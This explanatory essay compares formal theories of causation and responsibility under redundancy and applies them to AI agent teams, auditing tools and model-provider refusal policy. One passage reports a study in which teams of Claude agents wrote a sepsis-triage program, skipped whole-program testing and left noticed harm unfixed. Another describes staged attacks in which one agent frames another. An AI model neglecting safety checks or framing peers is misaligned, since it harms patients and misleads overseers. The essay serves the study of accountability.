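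Halpern proved that whatever is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions. Anyone with a positive degree of responsibility under the newer measure therefore has one under the older measure too, though the reverse does not always hold.

### Adding more wrongdoers

A gunman who acts alone in killing someone has a degree of responsibility of 1. If seven others fire fatal shots at the same moment, his degree falls to 1/8, although he did the same thing. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this conflicts with a standard principle of American tort law, that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease just because another also caused the injury. Omissions raise the same problem. Alechina and colleagues consider a plan that succeeds only if the team completes every task. If only one worker neglects a task, that worker has degree 1 for the failure. If ten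 workers each neglect a task, each has degree 1/10, so a worker who intends to neglect a task has a reason to want others to do the same.

One reply is that the degrees are not shares. The degrees of the six winners at 6–5 add up to 6, and those of the eleven winners at 11–0 add up to 11/6. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which applies the newer formula to systems of AI agents, states that the degrees need not sum to one. So a degree of 1/8 doesn't mean that the gunman should pay an eighth of the damages. But this reply doesn't answer the objection that each gunman's degree falls as more people join in.

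The number is more convincing as a measure of criticality. The more gunmen there are, the more of them would have had to act differently to save the victim, and the number correctly reflects this. It has little bearing on how much punishment each gunman deserves. The measure may still describe how people judge responsibility, since ratings in the team games also fell when more changes were needed to alter the outcome, but this does not show that the eighth gunman deserves less blame than a lone killer.

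### Braham and van Hees's account

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, offer a yes-or-no account on which responsibility does not shrink. An agent is responsible for an outcome if:

1. The agent chose the act autonomously.
2. The act was a NESS cause of the outcome.
3. The agent believed that some other available choice was less likely to be a cause of it.

Braham and Van Hees call the third condition the "avoidance potential". Each of the eight gunmen normally meets all three conditions, as each would if there were only two gunmen. The same is true of each winning voter, whether the vote is 11–0 or 6–5.

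The account responds to two worries about joint action. Dennis Thompson argued that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is often very difficult to hold any of them responsible, which he called the problem of many hands. Philip Pettit described a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees think such conclusions are drawn too quickly.

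They accept that responsibility comes in degrees, but not that causal contribution alone determines the degree. In a passage that McHugh (2020) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, they add as factors initiative, authority, gains from the activity and, perhaps hardest to assess, how voluntary the conduct was. None of these automatically decreases when another person joins in.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers restates the account using causal models and criticizes its second and third conditions. In Braham and van Hees's version, people's strategies affect the outcome with no steps in between, so it cannot distinguish a gunman whose bullet kills the victim from one whose bullet arrives too late.

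Allowing chains of NESS causes fixes this. But if only the second gunman shoots, the first gunman's not shooting counts as a NESS cause of the death, just as Suzy's not throwing did when only Billy threw. If the first gunman wrongly believed that he was holding a flare gun and that firing it would warn the victim, he also meets the third condition. He then counts as responsible for a death that only the second gunman caused. Beckers uses CNESS to avoid this result.

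The criticism of the third condition is that people can make themselves less likely to cause a harm by making the harm more likely. In Beckers's example, an assassin controls one of two switches connected to a bomb and thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will turn on the other.

| The assassin's switch | Chance of an explosion | Chance that the assassin's choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
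| Off | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| On | 1 | 0.4 |

The assassin turns their switch on, the other person leaves theirs off, and the bomb explodes. If both switches were on, the bomb would explode through a detonator that the assassin's switch does not affect. If only the other person's switch were on, leaving the assassin's switch off would activate a second, unnecessary detonator, and so would count as a cause. Under the third condition, the assassin's action does not count as a cause, even though it made the explosion certain.

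### Harming together and responsibility without causing

The accounts so far hold an agent responsible only if the agent's own act is a cause or part of one. Derek Parfit does not require this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If X and Y shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed the victim, neither act makes the victim worse off, given the other. Parfit argues that each act is still wrong, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. For Parfit, the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

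Such a group is much like a joint cause under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl version, except that we are not allowed to hold other facts fixed. It can therefore include people whose acts had no effect. In another of Parfit's cases, X gives someone a slow poison, but Y kills the victim before the poison works. The poison did not cause the death, yet X and Y together harm the victim. This verdict seems right if we are asking who acted wrongly. The same approach would be a poor account of what broke the bottle, since it would group Billy with Suzy.

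Parfit's test gives a stranger result when one person obeys another, as with the henchman who shoots only if the gang leader does. Beckers quotes a similar case from Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a whole gang follows the leader and any one shot would have been enough. Nobody would have fired if the leader had not acted, so the smallest group is the leader alone. The 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition also excludes the other members from every cause, a result Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable".

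Carolina Sartorio argues that people can be responsible for an outcome without causing it. In Sartorio's main example, a chemical leak will lead to an explosion unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same time. Each independently decides not to bother, and both seem responsible for the explosion. Suppose instead that one of the buttons was jammed. The other worker's failure to press then does not seem to be a cause, because pressing would not have prevented the explosion. But what this worker's omission caused should not depend on whether the other button stayed up because it was jammed or because a colleague didn't bother to press it. Sartorio concludes that neither worker's omission caused the explosion in the original case.

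Causation still has a role in this account. The explosion happened because the two workers did not both press their buttons. Each worker is responsible for that fact, and therefore for the explosion it caused.

The argument depends on the verdict about the jammed button. If A and B represent whether each button goes down, the equation for the explosion is E = ¬A ∨ ¬B, which has the same form as the equation for the two fires. The NESS test counts each failure as a cause, with or without a jam. Someone who accepts the test can agree with Sartorio that the two cases have the same causal structure and still hold that both omissions were causes. Hall's 2007 definition supports Sartorio instead if not pressing is the default, since it also did not count the two doctors who each withheld a dose as causes.

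### When the agent knows the harm will happen anyway

Accounts based on beliefs have little difficulty with backups that the agent doesn't know about. In a well-known kind of example from Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith without knowing that Black would otherwise have manipulated Jones into shooting Smith. Jones believes that Smith's life depends on the choice, and seems fully responsible. It is harder for these accounts to handle a gunman who fires while certain that someone else is about to fire a fatal shot at the same moment.

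Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blameworthiness by how much the agent could have reduced the probability of the harm. For an act a and an alternative a′,

δ = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′))

For each alternative a′, they multiply δ by (N − extra cost of a′)/N, where N is larger than the cost of any alternative, and then take the highest result. A smaller N gives more weight to cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but a small enough N brings Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

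For the gunman, δ is 0 because the victim will die either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention, but under their definition the gunman does not intend the death either. Roughly, people intend to affect an outcome if they would have no reason to prefer the act once that outcome was settled. The gunman already regards the death as settled, so he must be shooting for some other reason, such as money.

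If each gunman is certain that the other will shoot, neither is blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result "somewhat disconcerting". If fishermen destroy a fish stock, and each justifiably expected the others to overfish, each may have much less than an equal share of the blame. But as a group they could have saved the fish, so their blameworthiness as a single agent is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members, but leave the question to further research.

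Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible for the death. Under Beckers's definition, an agent is responsible if the act was a CNESS cause of the outcome and the agent believed that some alternative would have done one of two things:

- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The assassin who made the explosion certain meets the first condition. The gunman meets the second, because he could have held his fire without making the death any more likely.

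Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it. If a gunman thinks the other will fire with probability p, the degree is (1 − p) + α. A reliable assassin with a hesitant partner might have p = 0.1 and degree 0.9 + α, while the partner has p = 0.9 and degree 0.1 + α. A gunman who is certain the other will fire has degree α. Beckers does not say how large α should be, so this gunman is responsible under the definition, but to an unspecified degree.

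The table shows how the formal accounts apply to the gunman and to two other people who know that their choice makes no difference. The model is assumed to include the jam as a variable.

| Account | Gunman certain that another will fire | Gang member certain that the leader will fire | Worker who knows the other button is jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
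| Degree of blame with the 2015 formula | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Braham and van Hees | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beckers | Responsible, degree α | Responsible, degree α | Responsible, degree α |

Few people would hold the worker responsible for the explosion, since pressing the jammed button would not have prevented it. Yet on every account in the table, if the gunman is responsible, so is the worker. Beckers can reply that responsibility is weaker than blame, and that a theory of blame could still excuse the worker. Parfit's test does distinguish the gunman from the worker, because the gunmen together could have spared the victim, whereas no group of workers could have prevented the explosion with a jammed button. But the test does not count the gang member as responsible, even though the gang member fired a shot that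 was enough to kill.

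## Redundant acts by AI systems and groups of agents

Redundant causes arise easily in teams of AI agents. Several agents may have permission to do the same thing, agents retry tasks that seem to have failed, and scheduled programs step in when nobody else has acted. When something goes wrong, an investigator may find more than one act that was enough on its own to cause the harm.

### A deletion with two commands and a backup

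Suppose that at midnight a company's database deletes every record marked for deletion. One evening agent B wrongly marks the customer records, and agent A, working separately, marks them too. At 23:55 a scheduled job checks whether A has marked the records, and it would have marked them itself if A had not. At midnight the database deletes the records.

Let A = 1 and B = 1 mean that the two agents mark the records, S = 1 that the job is on the schedule, J = 1 that the job marks the records, and L = 1 that they are lost. Then:

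J = S ∧ ¬A
L = A ∨ B ∨ J

All the variables are 1 except J. The two agents' marks overdetermine the loss, like the two fires, and A's mark also preempts the job.

| Definition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Hall's production, NESS, CNESS | Cause | Cause |
| Hall, 2007 | Cause, if the job's being scheduled is a deviation | The same |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Cause | Cause |
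| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | Not a cause, unless the job might have failed | Cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim, 2026 | Cause | Cause |

None of these definitions counts the job as a cause. But anyone trying to prevent a repeat has to deal with the job too, because stopping both agents would not have saved the records. The smallest group that passes the but-for test is A, B and the job.

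Two of the results would be hard to defend in an investigation. Under the 2018 definition, B alone can be a cause, although both agents did the same thing, because A's inaction would have led the job to mark the records. Under Hall's 2007 definition, both agents are causes if someone added the job that day, but neither is a cause if the job is a normal part of the system, because then we cannot remove it.

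Each agent's degree of responsibility depends on the measure used. Under Chockler and Halpern's older measure, we keep the job inactive and suppose that the other agent did not mark the records. Only the second of these counts as a change, so each agent has degree 1/2. Under the newer measure, A and B form a joint cause of size 2 with a witness of size 1, so each has degree 1/3. The older measure also gives 1/3 if we rule out a reliable job failing to run and instead suppose that it was taken off the schedule.

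Now suppose the database deletes records as soon as a command arrives, and A's command arrives first. B's command then has nothing to delete, so this is late preemption. If the model includes this fact, B's degree is 0 under both measures. A's degree rises to 1 under the older measure but stays at 1/3 under the newer one, because the newer measure counts the two facts held fixed. A log that lists only the commands each agent sent would not show which of the two cases occurred.

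### Agents that respond to one another

The job acts only if A has not, and agents often respond to one another in this way. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) is an early study of such cases. In these decision processes, several agents act step by step, and each sees only part of the situation. Triantafyllou and colleagues translate the process into a structural causal model, with variables for what each agent knows as well as what it does.

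In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is not already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance. The smallest group of actions that passes the but-for test contains the first poisoning and the decision not to poison again, but it seems wrong to call that decision part of the cause of death.

Their definition divides such a group of actions in two. An action belongs to the cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the imagined world. The other actions become background conditions that we set as needed. In the deletion incident, A and B would have had the same information in either world, but the job would have found the records unmarked. The cause is therefore A's and B's marks together, with the job held inactive, just as under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl version.

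The two definitions differ on the following case. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim drinks both and dies. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The bodyguard's choice is a kind of switch, since it only determined which drink killed the victim. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the choice as a cause of the death, because the victim survives if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude it by requiring the cause and the background conditions to be minimal when taken together. Poisoning the wine passes the but-for test on its own, so the bodyguard's choice is unnecessary.

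They also change the measure of responsibility. If the assassin would have tried again, the newer formula gives a degree of 1/2 for the death, compared with 1 for an assassin who would have tried only once. An agent could therefore lower its degree by being ready to repeat its mistake, and developers often program software agents to retry. Their method prevents this reduction by not counting an agent's own background actions in its favour. If the scheduled job in the deletion incident were A's own retry, A's degree for that joint cause would be 1/2, while B's would stay at 1/3.

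In simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game in which players make repeated bids, the usual definitions often broke the two requirements. With 12 actions in a game, most games contained at least two actions that the Halpern–Pearl definition counted as parts of causes even though the player would have had different information in the imagined world. Correcting both kinds of violation changed the players' total degrees of responsibility, with the largest change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the method. The simulations show that the choice of definition matters in ordinary play, but they can't show which definition is right. A follow-up paper, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023), used a tree search to find causes with less computation before calculating responsibility.

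### Production first, then dependence

Audita, the auditing system that Du and Chen designed for AI agents and robots, combines production and dependence in a fixed order. Each agent signs its commands, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states what effect it intends. After an accident, Audita works through four steps:

1. Check whether the intended effect of each command occurred and carried through to the harm. Discard any command that fails.
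2. Grade the remaining commands using the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition and the newer formula.
3. Run the incident again without each proposed cause, and report the cause only if the risk of harm falls.
4. Check whether each agent violated a duty registered in advance. Only an agent that both violated a duty and helped cause the harm is culpable.

When both marks exist at midnight, A and B both pass the first step. The job never sent a command, so it would not appear in Audita's initial model, and each agent would get a degree of 1/2. But if the third step also reruns the scheduler, the job will mark the records, the loss will happen again, and the proposed cause will fail. Someone then has to add the job to the model and hold it inactive, which lowers both degrees to 1/3. When A's command arrives first, B's command fails the first step and B gets 0.

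Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner assigned work to three solvers, another agent combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. They measured error by adding up the differences between the reported degrees and the correct ones. The error was 0.159 for the version of Audita that did not see the right answers to the problems, 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named one culprit, and 0.223 for Shapley values, which average each agent's effect over different combinations of the others.

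In 138 of the 145 failures that Du and Chen examined, a solver and the agent combining the answers were both responsible, so methods that identify only one culprit were bound to do badly. But the degrees of responsibility treated as correct came from the same measure of responsibility and the same system of duties that Audita uses. Without its duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408, no better than that of a method that tests one change at a time. The results show that Audita applies its own standard accurately, but they do not establish whether courts or operators should adopt that standard.

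The same caution applies to Du and Chen's simulated robot accidents, on which Audita made no errors, but these accidents do show where simpler methods fail. When two commands were each enough to cause the harm, testing one command at a time identified neither. In 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita identified none, but the language model, Qwen2.5-72B, always named one, even when the prompt allowed the answer "none". Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

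Audita keeps causation separate from culpability partly because one agent can turn another's harmless act into a cause. Suppose an agent gives a harmful command only if a colleague has sent a routine message. The harm then depends on that message, which passes even the but-for test. Du and Chen staged such attacks in 600 incidents. The innocent agent had degree 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable, because it had violated no duty. This protection depends on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the causal facts, the findings of culpability changed in about 70% of cases.

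### Redundant steps in writing code

In systems that write software, agents pass each other plans and designs before any of them writes the final code. To find which of these intermediate results correct code depended on, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, divided them into 12 features, such as the problem statement, the data structures and the choice of programming language. They took runs in which the system had solved a problem, used a language model to introduce realistic errors into one or more features, and ran the system again.

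They looked for minimal combinations of features, where corrupting every feature made the code fail but corrupting only some of them did not. In a combination of two, the code worked if either feature was sound. This is the structure of the two fires, except that the outcome is a success. The programming language was usually redundant in this sense, since 78.8% of the minimal combinations that included it also required errors in other features. A developer who tested one feature at a time would often have concluded that the choice of language didn't matter.

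Lyu and colleagues infer that failures can come from incompatibilities between features that each look correct. Their experiment supports equally well the simpler explanation that later agents may be able to use the remaining sound information to correct one error, but not two together.

Each feature's score on a problem is the sum of (1/n)² over every minimal combination of n features that includes it, and these scores are then averaged over the problems. A feature that matters alone gets 1 for that, and each member of a pair gets 1/4, where the newer measure of responsibility would give 1/2. A feature's score also increases with the number of combinations it appears in, whereas the newer measure uses only the highest degree.

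To test the scores, people took 216 failed runs and clarified the three features with the highest scores. The system then produced correct code in 73.6% of these runs. When they put the same effort into three features chosen at random, by age, or by length, the rate was between 27.8% and 39.4%. The scores are therefore useful for deciding what to improve. But a clearer problem statement could make a run succeed even if it had originally failed for some other reason, so the test does not show what caused the original failures.

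### How many causes an investigator can list

Both measures of responsibility take the highest value over all the causes and witnesses, so an investigator who stops at the first cause may understate the degree of responsibility. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method proved to find every cause under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition. The method works backwards from the outcome to find which combinations of values would have prevented it, then checks which sets of variables could have produced those combinations.

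In the worst case, the number of checks grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables upstream of the outcome, because each of these variables can be part of the proposed cause, held fixed or left alone. The deletion incident has four upstream variables, which gives at most 81 checks. With 14 variables, the maximum is almost 4.8 million. The method can skip most of these checks in practice, but it has to store combinations of values, and their number doubles with each added yes-or-no variable. On a computer with 32 GB of memory, all 390 tests with up to 15 variables finished, while attempts with 16 ran out of memory.

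Audita has a similar limit. It took 0.92 seconds to analyse an incident with 8 interacting commands and 62.1 seconds with 14. To keep their search manageable, Lyu and colleagues allowed at most 100 runs per problem and combinations of at most five features, so they could miss larger combinations. A team of agents can send thousands of messages, so someone has to choose a few variables before any of these methods can start. That choice can change the verdict, as the scheduled job shows.

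Sampling is an alternative to listing every cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* draws witnesses at random and measures how often they show that the outcome depends on a factor. Its example is a bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her gender or only her credit score would not have changed the decision, so both factors fail the but-for test. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, the decision depends on her gender, which is the intuitive answer. SHAP, a popular method for explaining automated decisions, tends to divide responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit score. Sampling can miss a rare witness, and in the worst case finding one takes as much work as an exhaustive search.

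### Missed checks

Teams can also cause harm through what their members fail to do. Suppose eight agents build a medical program with a dangerous flaw. Any one of them could have found and fixed it by testing the whole program, but none did. The omissions are not redundant causes, even though the tests would have been redundant, because any one test would have prevented the harm. The harm therefore depends on each omission, and each has degree 1 under both measures. The same was true of the neighbours who could each have rung the fire alarm.

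The omissions become redundant if preventing the harm takes more than one agent. Suppose instead that the program has two dangerous parts, and a different agent is responsible for testing and fixing each. If neither agent tests and fixes its part, each omission has degree 1/2. The omissions are like those of the two sprinklers that failed to turn on, and whether Hall's 2007 definition counts them as causes again depends on the default.

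Agents check less when they work in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, but the budget was too small for that, so the agents had to choose between the goal and the budget. The researchers compared a model working alone with a team of nine copies of it, one manager and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single model's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

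The transcripts suggest why. The coders tended to keep to their assigned parts, so the teams were less likely to test the complete program or notice harm. They were also less likely to try to fix the harm they did notice. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours statistically, 84% of the average gap disappeared. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the behaviours clearly explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

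The 84% is a finding about general causation, so we can't infer from it why a particular program missed a particular patient. In some runs a coder might have found the problem and the manager might still have chosen to save money. To decide whether one coder's missed test was a cause, an investigator would need a model of that run, including what the others would have done with the result.

Mutual review gave more chances to notice a problem but did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Naming a lead also makes responsibility easier to assess afterwards. Audita, for example, treats a missing action as a possible cause only if some agent had a registered duty to perform it. If eight agents could have tested the program but none had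 a duty to, Audita would find no culpable omission.

### Help that is available elsewhere

When a user asks an AI model for dangerous help that another company's model would also provide, the developer faces a choice with the same structure as the example of the two fires. If H = 1 means that the user causes harm, and P1 and P2 stand for help from the two providers, then H = P1 ∨ P2.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses dependence to decide which risks to track. One criterion is that a risk be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. That date keeps recent AI models out of the comparison, so two developers can't each dismiss a risk by pointing to the other's latest model.

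Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should weigh several considerations, including how much its help would add to what is freely available and whether it would be a direct contributor to a harm or a more distant cause. The first consideration concerns dependence, while the second is closer to production, and the two can conflict. If Claude writes a harmful program that the user could download elsewhere, it adds little but contributes directly. If it explains an obscure fact that the user later misuses, it may add a lot but is a more distant cause. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, the constitution leaves such conflicts to Claude's judgment.

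Suppose that providers considered only dependence, and allowed their models to help whenever the harm would happen anyway. While every provider refuses, any one of them would make the harm happen by helping, so the standard requires each to keep refusing. But once one provider helps, the harm no longer depends on any of the others, and the standard permits them all to help. If they do, the harm no longer depends on the first provider either, so the standard gives it no reason to stop. Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's fishermen, the providers could have prevented the harm as a group.

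OpenAI's framework allows some of this reasoning. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. If every company followed that last condition, safeguards could still fall, but only to just above the level of the least careful company.

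Anthropic's constitution departs further from dependence in its discussion of illegitimate seizures of power. It says these have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". One soldier's refusal rarely stops a coup, so a standard based only on dependence would excuse almost every soldier who obeyed. The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best policy for responding to all of them. This makes sense for a model with many copies because the copies will tend to answer alike, so the harm may depend on their shared policy even when it does not depend on any single answer.

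There is still a good case for dependence when the alternative source is a library book. Even if every AI provider refused, the user could read the book, so refusal would protect nobody and deny an answer to students, doctors and other legitimate users. Resources for safety work are also limited, and they do the most good where a safeguard would change what happens. A standard based only on production would not help decide where to put them, since it would treat a fact from a school textbook and a newly discovered method as equal contributions if a criminal used both.

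The standard, applied carefully, is also less permissive than it sounds, because alternatives are rarely perfect. Suppose a user is certain to misuse the answer and has only one other provider to ask, which would refuse three times out of ten. Helping that user raises the probability of harm by 0.3. Help can also make the harm cheaper or faster to carry out, or make it possible for someone less skilled. A provider that says the information is "available anyway" has to show that this user could have found it and used it equally well.
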